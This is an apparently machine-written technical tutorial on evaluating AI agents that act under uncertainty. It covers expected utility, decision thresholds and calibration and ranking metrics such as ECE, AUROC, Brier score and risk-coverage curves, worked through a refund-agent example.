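# Evaluating AI systems that choose actions under uncertainty, beyond calibration and ranking metrics

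## From predictions to actions: the concepts needed

An AI system working under uncertainty must produce an output before anyone can know whether it is the right one. When the output is a prediction, the standard tests are to compare the system's stated probabilities with what later happened and to check whether it gave higher scores to the right cases. Many systems now also act on their predictions by issuing refunds, editing code, placing orders or handing cases to a person. An evaluation then has to cover the results of those actions, including the rare and severe ones. The concepts for doing so come from decision theory (the study of choice when outcomes are uncertain), from the statistics of forecasting and from financial risk management.

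### One refund request, from belief to outcome

A language model connected to a retailer's order system can act as an agent that handles refund requests. When a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, the agent can pay, refuse, or pass the request to a human. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade the work of agents, uses a very similar retail refund agent. The agent's written rules are to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility before moving any money, refund exactly the authorised amount, and escalate if the customer is not eligible.

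The agent cannot observe whether the customer's claim is true. It uses evidence, such as the order record and the courier's scan, to form a belief, meaning a probability that the claim is true. A decision rule turns the belief into an action, and the outcome depends on both the action and the facts. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) writes the hidden fact as the state *s*, the evidence as the observation *o*, and the action as *a*. The action comes from a **policy** π(*a*|*o*), the rule the system uses to choose an action based on the evidence. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, does not specify how a policy works internally, so a model plus a human who approves its larger payments also counts as one.

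**Utility** is a number for how good an outcome is, and **loss** is utility with the sign reversed. For the refund agent, some invented utilities will do:

| Action | Claim is valid | Claim is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | +10 | −40 |
| Refuse | −30 | +5 |
| Pass to a human | −4 | −4 |

Using the human's time lowers utility by 4 whatever the facts are. Simeone treats abstention, which means declining to act or deferring to someone else, as another action, and describes assigning it either a fixed utility, as in this table, or the utility of whatever the human finally does.

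The **expected utility** of an action is its average utility over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities given the evidence:

$$U(a \mid o) = \sum_s p(s \mid o)\, u(s,a)$$

If the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the claim being valid, paying it has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Refusing has an expected value of −26.5 and passing the claim to a human has −4, so the agent should pay. At a probability of 0.7, the expected value of paying drops to −5, so the agent should pass the claim to a human. At 0.1, refusing is best, with an expected value of +1.5.

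An evaluator cares about many requests, though, and so needs to look at the **outcome distribution**, which is the set of results a policy can produce in a given environment, with their probabilities. Suppose that in every 100 requests, the agent's belief is 0.9 for 60, 0.7 for 30 and 0.1 for 10, and that these beliefs match the facts. One policy picks the action with the highest expected utility each time, while another pays every claim.

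| Outcome | Utility | Best action each time | Pay every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a valid claim | +10 | 54% | 76% |
| Pays an invalid claim | −40 | 6% | 24% |
| Passes to a human | −4 | 30% | 0% |
| Refuses a valid claim | −30 | 1% | 0% |
| Refuses an invalid claim | +5 | 9% | 0% |
| **Expected utility per request** | | **+1.95** | **−2.00** |

Both policies have the same beliefs, so they get the same score on any metric that evaluates only beliefs. The gap of almost four points per request comes entirely from the decision rule.

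In practice these percentages are unknown, so Duffey estimates them by simulation. Duffey executes the policy from start to finish *N* times, computes the utility of each run, and averages the utilities to estimate expected utility. A run is one complete execution, and a trajectory is the record of its steps. The same runs also give an estimate of the tail, which here is the requests that end at −40. The tail has its own measures, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss within the worst fraction of outcomes.

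### Grading the beliefs

The calculation above assumed that the agent's beliefs were accurate. Three common metrics test such beliefs, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) applies all three to agents. For each task, the metrics use a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 and an outcome *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the refund agent, *c* is the stated probability that its proposed action is the right one. Suppose it handles ten requests. It states 0.9 on five of them, and all five actions are right. It states 0.6 on the other five, and two are right.

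**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The condition for perfect calibration is

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

so that, in the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A finite sample rarely contains enough cases at any exact value of *p* to check this. The usual remedy is to sort the cases into bins of similar confidence. The **expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over *M* bins, weighted by the number of cases in each:

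$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\, \left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

The refund agent was right every time when its confidence was 0.9, a gap of 0.1, and right 40% of the time when its confidence was 0.6, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the cases, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. If all ten requests go into one wide bin, the average confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.7. The ECE falls to 0.05 because the agent's underconfidence on one group cancels half of its overconfidence on the other. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its binning scheme. Simeone warns that ECE depends on the number and width of the bins, and calls it a biased and inconsistent estimator.

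**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, grades the ranking of cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 corresponds to chance and 1 to perfect separation. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the quantity to radiologists with 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, that one reader had rated from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". They compared every abnormal scan with every normal one, 2,958 pairs in all. A pair scored 1 if the abnormal scan had the more suspicious rating and one half if the ratings tied. The total was 2,642, which gives an area of 0.893. In symbols, with *i* running over successes and *j* over failures,

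$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#(c_i = c_j)}{n_{\text{success}} \times n_{\text{failure}}}$$

The refund agent has seven successes and three failures, which make 21 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 15 of them, and the other six are ties at 0.6. Each tie counts as half a point, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. Ties matter for any agent that reports confidence in round numbers. Rabanser and colleagues print the formula without the half point for ties, which gives 0.71 on these ten requests.

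The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Each of the five successes at 0.9 contributes 0.01, each of the two successes at 0.6 contributes 0.16, and each of the three failures at 0.6 contributes 0.36. The sum is 1.45, and dividing it by the ten predictions gives a score of 0.145. A perfect score is 0.

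The Brier score is a **proper scoring rule**, a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier in 1950 was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". To see that he found one, let the forecaster believe that an event has probability *q* and report *p* instead. The expected score is

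$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when *p* = *q*. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. If the penalty were the absolute difference |*p* − *y*|, honest reporting would not minimize it, because the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

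The metrics come apart as soon as the refund agent attaches other numbers to the same ten actions:

| Confidence on the two groups of five | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (as above) | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.145 |
| 0.99 and 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.221 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 1.0 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.120 |

Inflating the confidence doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Stating the overall success rate of 0.7 for every request is perfectly calibrated on this sample but gives no information about which requests are risky. Weather forecasters call this a climatological forecast, meaning one that always gives the long-run frequency. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, their term for how concentrated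 the predicted probabilities are. The Brier score penalizes both inflated confidence and uninformative forecasts, and it is lowest in the last row, where each group's confidence equals its success rate.

Papers differ on whether higher or lower values of these scores are better, so published tables can be misread. Waghmare and Ziegel treat a score as a penalty, so lower is better, while Gneiting and Raftery treat it as a reward. Rabanser and colleagues report one minus the ECE and one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better on all their metrics.

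### The decision threshold

A confidence of 0.8 is neither high nor low until someone sets the price of a mistake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, work with the simplest payoffs that make the point. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and abstaining earns 0. With confidence *c*, the expected utility of acting is

$$c \cdot 1 + (1-c)(-\lambda) = c(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

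Acting is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more, which rearranges to

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The right-hand side is the **decision threshold**.

| Cost of a wrong action, λ | Threshold | 100 actions taken exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 right, 50 wrong: 50 − 50 = 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 90 right, 10 wrong: 90 − 90 = 0 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99 right, 1 wrong: 99 − 99 = 0 |

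Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the tolerable error rate by a factor of ten, from 10% to 1%. Acting at a given distance below the threshold also loses more expected utility as λ grows, because the expected utility of acting is (1 + λ)(*c* − threshold). An agent that acts when *c* is 0.9 and λ is 99 loses 9 points per action on average.

The same rule can also give the penalty for a chosen threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state a confidence target *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for mistakes, which makes *t* the threshold. A target of 0.5 implies a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 implies a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, though the paper prints 2. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so the threshold is zero and a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of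 4, which implies a threshold of 0.8, to grade commercial assistants that answer questions from a collection of documents. It applies the penalty afterwards, without telling the assistants, so it measures how often they abstain by default.

The zero for abstaining is a convenience, and moving it moves the threshold. One of the prompts in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Answering now has to beat 0.4, so the threshold is 0.7, where a zero for abstaining would have put it at 0.5. For any three payoffs,

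$$\text{threshold} = \frac{u_{\text{abstain}} - u_{\text{wrong}}}{u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}}$$

In the refund table, the threshold for paying rather than passing the request to a human is (−4 + 40)/(10 + 40) = 0.72. If the support desk gets busy and the payoff for a handover falls from −4 to −10, the threshold drops to 0.6, and the agent should pay some claims that it should previously have handed over, even though the model has not changed. The derivation assumes that *c* is the true probability of being right, and it averages over outcomes without giving extra weight to the worst ones.

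### What changes when outputs are actions

**Some errors do more harm than others.** ECE, AUROC and the Brier score give two errors made at the same confidence the same weight, however much harm each one does. Rabanser and colleagues object that a plain success rate also fails to separate a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a support agent may offer a small goodwill credit, but a larger refund needs approval from Finance, which the agent does not have. Offering a slightly ungenerous credit and promising the larger refund are both mistakes, but only the promise commits the company to paying money that nobody approved.

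**Actions alter what happens next.** Simeone's framework assumes an agent that acts once and cannot modify its environment, which describes a forecaster better than an agent in conversation. *CARE* (2026) documents a refund inquiry that a production customer-service agent handled in August 2026. The customer named one merchant, but the agent looked up an order from another, delivered three days earlier, and showed the customer that order's card. The customer confirmed the card, so the agent's own mistake had produced new evidence. The conversation ended in a transfer to a human, and no one had checked the intended order.

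**Evaluators can't observe the outcomes of actions that weren't taken.** A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, so a weather service can check every forecast it makes. But when a refund agent refuses a claim, the log records only how the customer reacted to the refusal. An evaluator can only estimate what would have happened if the agent had paid.

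## What calibration guarantees to a decision maker, and where the guarantee ends

Calibration matters for decisions because of the following theorem. Suppose a system's forecasts of an event's probability are perfectly calibrated, and the utility of each action depends only on the action and on whether the event happens. Then no rule for choosing an action from the forecast alone has a higher expected utility than the **best response**, which treats the forecast as the true probability and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

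### Why the best response wins

If the agent is perfectly calibrated, 21 of the 30 refund requests to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are valid and 9 are not. As before, paying averages −5 per request and passing them to a human averages −4, while refusing averages −19.5. A rule based only on the probability can't separate the valid requests from the invalid ones, so it can't average better than −4, which the best response achieves. The same reasoning applies to the requests at 0.9 and at 0.1.

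In general, let *u*(1, *a*) and *u*(0, *a*) be the utilities of action *a* when the event does and doesn't happen, and let δ be any rule that maps forecasts to actions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[u(y,\delta(p))] = \mathbb{E}\big[p\,u(1,\delta(p)) + (1-p)\,u(0,\delta(p))\big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \{p\,u(1,a) + (1-p)\,u(0,a)\}\Big]$$

The equality holds because calibration means that the event happens in a fraction *p* of the cases with forecast *p*. The inequality holds because δ(*p*) is one of the actions included in the maximum. The best response attains the right-hand side, which completes the proof. Simeone gives the same argument for outcomes with any number of possible values.

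Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, split the result into two guarantees. "No regrets" is the optimality just proved. "No surprises" means that the decision maker's average utility equals the value computed from the forecasts alone. That is why the refund agent's +1.95 per request could be calculated from its beliefs before any customer had received a payment.

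The comparison covers only rules that use no information about the case except the forecast. It also assumes that the system acts on its stated forecast, which some language models don't do.

### What miscalibration costs

No real forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so a decision maker needs to know how much utility they can lose from a given amount of miscalibration. Hu and Wu (2024) show in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* that ECE is a poor guide to this. In their example, a forecaster predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of the days, and it rains on 20% of them. On the other half, the forecaster predicts a 60% chance, and it rains on 80% of them. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because they would make the same choices with the corrected probabilities.

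Someone with different payoffs would lose something. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worth 1 on a rainy day and 0 on a dry one, and leaving it at home is worth 0.3 whatever the weather. The decision threshold is then 0.3, so this person carries the umbrella on the 40% days. On those days, carrying it is worth 0.2 on average and leaving it at home is worth 0.3. The person therefore loses an average of 0.1 on half of the days, or 0.05 per day overall. A forecast error causes a loss only if it moves the forecast across the threshold, and the threshold depends on the payoffs.

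Hu and Wu therefore define the **Calibration Decision Loss** (CDL) in two steps. For one decision problem, they compute how much the average payoff would rise if each forecast were replaced by the frequency that actually goes with it. They then take the largest such gain over all decision problems whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They prove that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

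so a small ECE does limit the damage, often pessimistically. The loss scales with the range of the payoffs, though. The refund agent's utilities run from −40 to +10, a range of 50, so an ECE of 0.02 guarantees only that miscalibration costs it no more than 50 × 0.04 = 2 points per request. Its whole expected utility was 1.95.

A forecaster with a known customer doesn't need to satisfy every possible decision maker. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, build this into **decision calibration**. They fix a set of loss functions and consider the best-response rules that go with them. A forecaster is decision calibrated for the set if, for each loss ℓ and each of those rules δ with the same available actions,

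$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat{y},\delta(p))] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(y,\delta(p))]$$

Here *ŷ* is an outcome drawn at random from the forecast and *y* is the real outcome. The decision maker can compute the left-hand side in advance. If the equality holds, the decision maker's estimate of its own average loss is right, and it can't lower that loss by switching to the rule of another decision maker in the set.

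The usual calibration check on a classifier uses only the probability of the most likely answer. Zhao and colleagues prove that passing it perfectly is equivalent to decision calibration for one narrow family of problems, in which a right answer has a loss of 0, any wrong answer has a loss of 1, and "I don't know" has a fixed loss in between. Many tests of language models score abstention this way, but these losses don't fit an agent for which some wrong actions are worse than others.

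Decision calibration also requires less data than full calibration. The data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. For decision makers who choose among a limited number of actions, Zhao and colleagues give a correction procedure whose data needs grow only polynomially with the number of outcomes. On images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the procedure led to better decisions than earlier correction methods. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that a decision maker who prepares for the least favourable truth consistent with decision calibration should still choose the best response to the forecast.

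### Measuring decision loss from a finite sample

No sample is large enough to estimate CDL when forecasts can take any value, which is a serious practical defect. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who issues probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every forecast in a sample is different, so in hindsight one can replace each forecast with the outcome that followed it. The Brier score then appears to improve by at least 1/9, whatever the sample size, although the true decision loss is zero.

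Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, describe this as a tension between two requirements. A measure is testable if a finite sample can estimate it, and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable but, for continuous forecasts, not testable. The distance from calibration, which measures how far the forecasts are from the nearest perfectly calibrated ones, is testable but not actionable. Suppose an event happens 75% of the time, and a forecaster says slightly less than 0.75 whenever it is going to happen and slightly more whenever it isn't. These forecasts are very close to the calibrated constant forecast of 0.75, yet anyone who uses 0.75 as a decision threshold gets every decision wrong.

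Their compromise is the Cutoff Calibration Error, which adds up the forecast errors inside an interval *I* of forecast values, lets positive and negative errors cancel, and reports the worst interval:

$$\text{Cutoff} = \sup_{I}\, \big|\,\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,\mathbf{1}\{p \in I\}]\,\big|$$

In the earlier calibration example of ten refund requests, the five at 0.9 contribute 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the five at 0.6 contribute −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.10. The worst interval contains only the second group, so the error is 0.10, compared with an ECE of 0.15. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, in a choice between two actions, no monotone adjustment of the forecasts can lower the expected loss by more than twice this error. Their loss is *t* for a false alarm and 1 − *t* for a miss, where *t* is the threshold. An adjustment is monotone if a higher forecast never leads to a lower adjusted one. They justify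 this restriction by arguing that nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

Bairaktari and colleagues reject the restriction because it weakens the guarantee for forecasters whose errors aren't monotone. Instead, they have the decision maker round each forecast to a grid and then play the best response to the rounded number. Rounding puts many cases at each grid point, so their outcomes can be averaged. The resulting measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, uses a grid for which the rounding error and the measured decision loss are about equal.

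| Measure | Decision rules it protects against | Estimation error with *T* cases |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | All | Does not shrink |
| ECE on a suitable grid | All, if forecasts are rounded first | About *T*^(−1/3) |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | Monotone adjustments | About *T*^(−1/2) |
| Soft-Binned CDL | All, if forecasts are rounded first | About *T*^(−1/2), times a logarithmic factor |

Cutting the estimation error to a tenth takes about a thousand times as much data at the rate in the second row and a hundred times as much at the rate in the third. In the experiments by Bairaktari and colleagues, Soft-Binned CDL still tracked the actual decision loss when the best correction was not monotone, but the Cutoff error no longer did. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and proves that it is both testable and actionable.

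So an evaluator can now estimate, with a known margin of error, how much an agent loses by trusting its own forecasts. But all of these measures take the information in the forecasts as given, assume that payoffs don't vary among cases with the same forecast, and use average utility.

### A calibrated forecaster can be useless

The theorem only ranks rules that use the same forecasts, so it doesn't show whether those forecasts are worth using. A forecaster that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, like the constant 0.7 earlier, and so has a CDL of zero. For the 100 refund requests, the base rate is 0.76. An agent that best responds to this forecast pays every claim, because 0.76 is above the threshold of 0.72, and averages −2.00 per request. An agent that best responds to the more informative forecasts, which are also calibrated, averages +1.95.

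A slightly miscalibrated forecaster can be a better choice than a calibrated one for every decision maker. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, consider a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always predicts a 50% chance of rain, so it is calibrated. Another predicts 100% on 99% of the rainy days and 0% on 99% of the dry ones. On the remaining days it predicts 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or 51% when the true frequency is 49%. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, but nobody does worse by following it instead of the first, whatever their payoffs. Someone who only wants to predict correctly whether it will rain is right on about 99.5% of days with the second forecaster and 50% with the first.

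Feng and colleagues quantify this comparison with the informativeness gap, the largest payoff advantage that one forecaster has over another across all suitably scaled decision problems. The measure applies even if either forecaster is miscalibrated. An evaluator choosing which of two models to deploy would find this more useful than two separate calibration errors. AUROC would also show that the constant forecaster is uninformative, but it misses other problems.

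### When the errors fall where the stakes are high

The refund example used one table of utilities for all requests. When severity varies, a single calibration check can hide an error in the actions that matter most. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gives each a 1% chance of causing harm. Ten harms occur, exactly as forecast. But the actions are of two kinds:

| | 100 severe actions | 900 mild actions | All 1,000 |
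|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if harm occurs | 1,000 | 1 | |
| Stated chance of harm | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| True chance of harm | 5% | 0.56% | 1% |
| Expected harms | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Loss implied by the forecasts | 1,000 | 9 | 1,009 |
| Expected loss | 5,000 | 5 | 5,005 |

The ECE is zero, and the forecasts understate the expected loss by a factor of five. With *s* for the severity of an action, *q* for its true chance of harm and *p* for the stated one, the gap is

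$$\sum_i s_i\,(q_i - p_i) = 100 \times 1000 \times 0.04 \;-\; 900 \times 1 \times 0.0044 = 3{,}996$$

Calibration makes the errors *q* − *p* sum to zero, but it does not limit their sum when each error is multiplied by its severity.

The agent also makes worse decisions. Suppose a human check incurs a loss of 20 and always prevents the harm. The stated forecast implies an expected loss of 10 for a severe action, so the agent skips the check, but the true expected loss is 50. Over all 100 severe actions, skipping the check leads to an expected loss of 5,000, while checking would have led to a loss of 2,000.

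These results are consistent with the theorem, which assumed that utility depends only on the action and the event. Here it also depends on which case the agent is handling. Zhao and colleagues explicitly state the corresponding assumption that the loss doesn't depend directly on the input. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) concludes more generally that calibration on a set of events is useful only to someone who cares equally about each of them. Calibration gives the number of events that will happen but not which ones, and this matters when the stakes are unequal.

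The pattern in the table is easy to miss in practice because severe actions are usually a small share of the total. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give a medical example of a disease-risk model that is calibrated for the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a rare medical history. The problem would also be hard to detect with a proper scoring rule. In the example above, the expected Brier score is 0.0099 with the stated forecasts and 0.0097 with the true probabilities. Using the true probabilities improves the score by under 2% but corrects the expected loss by a factor of five.

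When stakes differ between cases, a guarantee has to limit the error in each case's probability, and higher stakes leave less room for error. In *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the average error in predicted loss is at most the largest possible loss times the average error in the individual probabilities. If a harm would cause a loss of 1,000, an error of one percentage point in its probability changes the expected loss by 10.

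### Calibrating within groups of equal stakes

A good way to address this problem is to check calibration separately within each level of severity. Höltgen proves that if the forecasts are calibrated on every set of cases that share the same utility, the total utility computed from the forecasts equals the total the decision maker actually receives. In the example, the forecasts would have to average 5% on the severe actions and 0.56% on the mild ones, and the implied loss would be 5,005. An agent with those forecasts would also have reason to pay for the human checks.

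The repair requires more data, mostly from the severe group. An extra harm adds 1,000 to the total loss if the action is severe and 1 if it is mild. In Höltgen's version for approximate calibration, the permitted error in each group therefore shrinks in proportion to the stakes and to the number of distinct utility values. Estimating a 5% harm rate to within one percentage point, at two standard errors, takes about 1,900 severe actions. If a tenth of the agent's actions are severe, the evaluator needs a log of about 19,000 actions.

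Severity usually has more than two levels, so the evaluator has to group similar stakes together. Höltgen shows that the resulting error in the total is at most the width of the utility bins times the number of forecasts. For 1,000 actions and bins 10 units wide, that bound is 10,000, twice the total expected loss in the example. Real data would rarely come close to this worst case, but the bound suggests that a coarse label such as "high severity" may not be enough when losses within the label vary a lot.

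Calibration within many groups, which may overlap, is called **multicalibration**. It requires more data as the number of groups grows, and theorists now know fairly precisely how much more. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) studies how many cases a learner needs to produce forecasts with an error of at most ε. Without groups, the number grows as 1/ε². With a fixed number of groups, it grows as 1/ε² times the number of cells into which the groups divide the cases. If the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, the number of cases grows as 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times.

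The error measure in that result weights each group by its share of the cases, so the severe actions in the example, which are 10% of the total and off by four percentage points, contribute an error of only 0.004. An error target that looks strict can therefore miss the problem entirely, and an evaluator should also report the unweighted error within the severe group. The computationally efficient method for a fixed number of groups has another limitation, because it predicts the average outcome in each cell. This gets the total loss right, but like the constant forecaster, it can't identify which severe actions within a cell are about to go wrong.

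### Average utility and the worst outcomes

Even when forecasts are informative and calibrated at every level of severity, the best response to them maximizes average utility. Suppose an action earns 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 50 with probability 0.01, and the alternative is a certain gain of 0.4. The expected utilities are 0.49 and 0.40, so the best response is to take the gamble every time. Someone who can't withstand a loss of 50 should decline, but calibration provides no reason to stop maximizing expected utility.

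A decision maker also can't tell from calibrated forecasts for single actions whether harms will occur together. Suppose there are many batches of 1,000 actions, and each action has a calibrated 1% chance of harm. If the harms are independent, a batch has about 10, and fewer than one batch in 500 has more than 20. If they all come from a shared fault that affects one batch in a hundred, that batch has 1,000 harms and the other 99 have none. The forecasts, the ECE and the expected loss are the same in both cases.

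Calibration within groups of equal stakes helps a little here. Höltgen points out that it lets a decision maker predict how many times each level of utility will occur over the set of cases, including the worst levels. In the example with 1,000 actions, the stated forecasts implied one severe harm and the corrected ones imply five. A decision maker could use these counts to pursue a goal other than the best average utility, but would need a different decision rule. Höltgen gives the example of a person who cares only about the worst day and so takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above zero.

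Other goals can call for a different kind of forecast. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies an agent that wants the highest utility it can secure with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The paper shows that such an agent can act optimally using a prediction set, which is a set of outcomes that contains the true one with at least that probability. The agent chooses the action whose worst result within the set is best. The set must be chosen to suit the agent's utilities. The guarantee limits how often the agent falls below the promised utility, but not how far below it falls.

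To limit the size of the worst losses, an evaluator has to measure losses directly. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) starts from a policy that uses a model's probabilities to keep CVaR low. This policy is generally suboptimal when the model is wrong, so the method runs it on separate cases with known outcomes and uses the resulting losses to certify, at a chosen confidence level, that the true CVaR is below a target.

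## What ranking metrics miss, in single decisions and in long tasks

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, while an agent's decisions depend on which scores reach its threshold. An agent can therefore reverse every decision without changing its AUROC.

### The same ranking with different decisions

The refund agent receives five requests. It pays when its stated probability of a valid claim is at least 0.72, and in this example it passes everything else to a human. As before, paying a valid claim is worth +10, paying an invalid one −40 and a handover −4. The table gives three possible sets of scores for the same requests.

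| Request | Claim | High scores | Low scores | Spread scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| B | Valid | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| C | Invalid | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| D | Valid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | Invalid | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| **Requests paid** | | All five | None | A and B |
| **Total utility** | | −50 | −20 | +8 |

The valid claim has the higher score in five of the six valid-invalid pairs, all except D and C. Each low score is 0.3 below the corresponding high score, and this shift changes every decision but not the ranking.

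No threshold on this ranking yields more than +8. An evaluator with enough past cases with known outcomes could find a good threshold for any of the three columns, and in that sense AUROC measures how useful the scores could be. AUROC also suits some fixed quotas, such as when a team always reviews the two least certain requests, because only the order matters. But an agent that calculates its threshold from payoffs, as in the first section, needs scores that are accurate probabilities.

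Agents' stated confidence is often far from their actual success rate. In *Last Step Matters*, a 2026 study of long tasks, agents halfway through a run stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Lowering all the confidence scores while keeping their order would leave AUROC unchanged, but could change which runs clear a fixed threshold. AUROC is still the main metric in recent work on agents. Bouchard and Chauhan use it in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) to compare confidence measures for five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. They note that they did not test whether acting on the scores would improve outcomes.

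### Risk–coverage curves

Some agents act only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. Such an agent's **coverage** is the share of cases on which it acts, and its **selective risk** is the error rate among those cases. Lowering the threshold raises coverage. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at each level of coverage, and the area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it, with lower values being better.

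For the five requests above, acting on the top one or two gives a risk of 0. Acting on three gives 1/3, on four 1/4 and on all five 2/5. The average of these five values is an AURC of 0.20. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this average as the expected risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Nobody runs a support desk that way. A desk with enough staff to review a fifth of all requests cares about the risk at 80% coverage, and the area can point to the wrong agent:

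| Outcomes, from most to least confident | AURC | Risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The first agent has half the area but makes twice as many errors at the coverage the desk will use.

Part of the gap in area comes from how AURC weights errors. The second agent's most confident action is wrong, and that one error counts in the numerator at every coverage, including the lowest, where it makes the risk 100%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gives too much weight to high-confidence failures. The paper divides the number of errors by all cases instead of only the accepted ones, and calls the area under the resulting curve AUGRC. The two agents in the table have AUGRCs of 0.20 and 0.24,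 which are much closer than their AURCs. In the paper's tests, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of confidence methods on five of six image datasets.

Traub and colleagues still defend using the area under the curve to develop and benchmark methods, because a result at one threshold may not hold at another. For a particular application, they recommend fixed operating points. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that, for agents, both the curve and its area also ignore the consequences of stopping partway through a task, when some of the work is done and some actions may be irreversible.

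### Expected cost and net benefit

If the payoffs are known, an evaluator can calculate what the decisions cost. For the refund agent, paying an invalid claim is 36 points worse than a handover, and handing over a valid claim is 14 points worse than paying it. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.72 and 0.28. The **expected cost** is then

$$0.72 \times P(\text{pays, invalid}) + 0.28 \times P(\text{hands over, valid})$$

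This is 0.288 for the high scores, 0.168 for the low scores and 0.056 for the spread scores. Multiplying each figure by 50 converts it back into points lost per request, compared with paying every valid claim and handing over every invalid one.

**Net benefit** expresses the same comparison as a gain over never acting. At threshold *t*, with *n* cases,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{right actions}}{n} - \frac{\text{wrong actions}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

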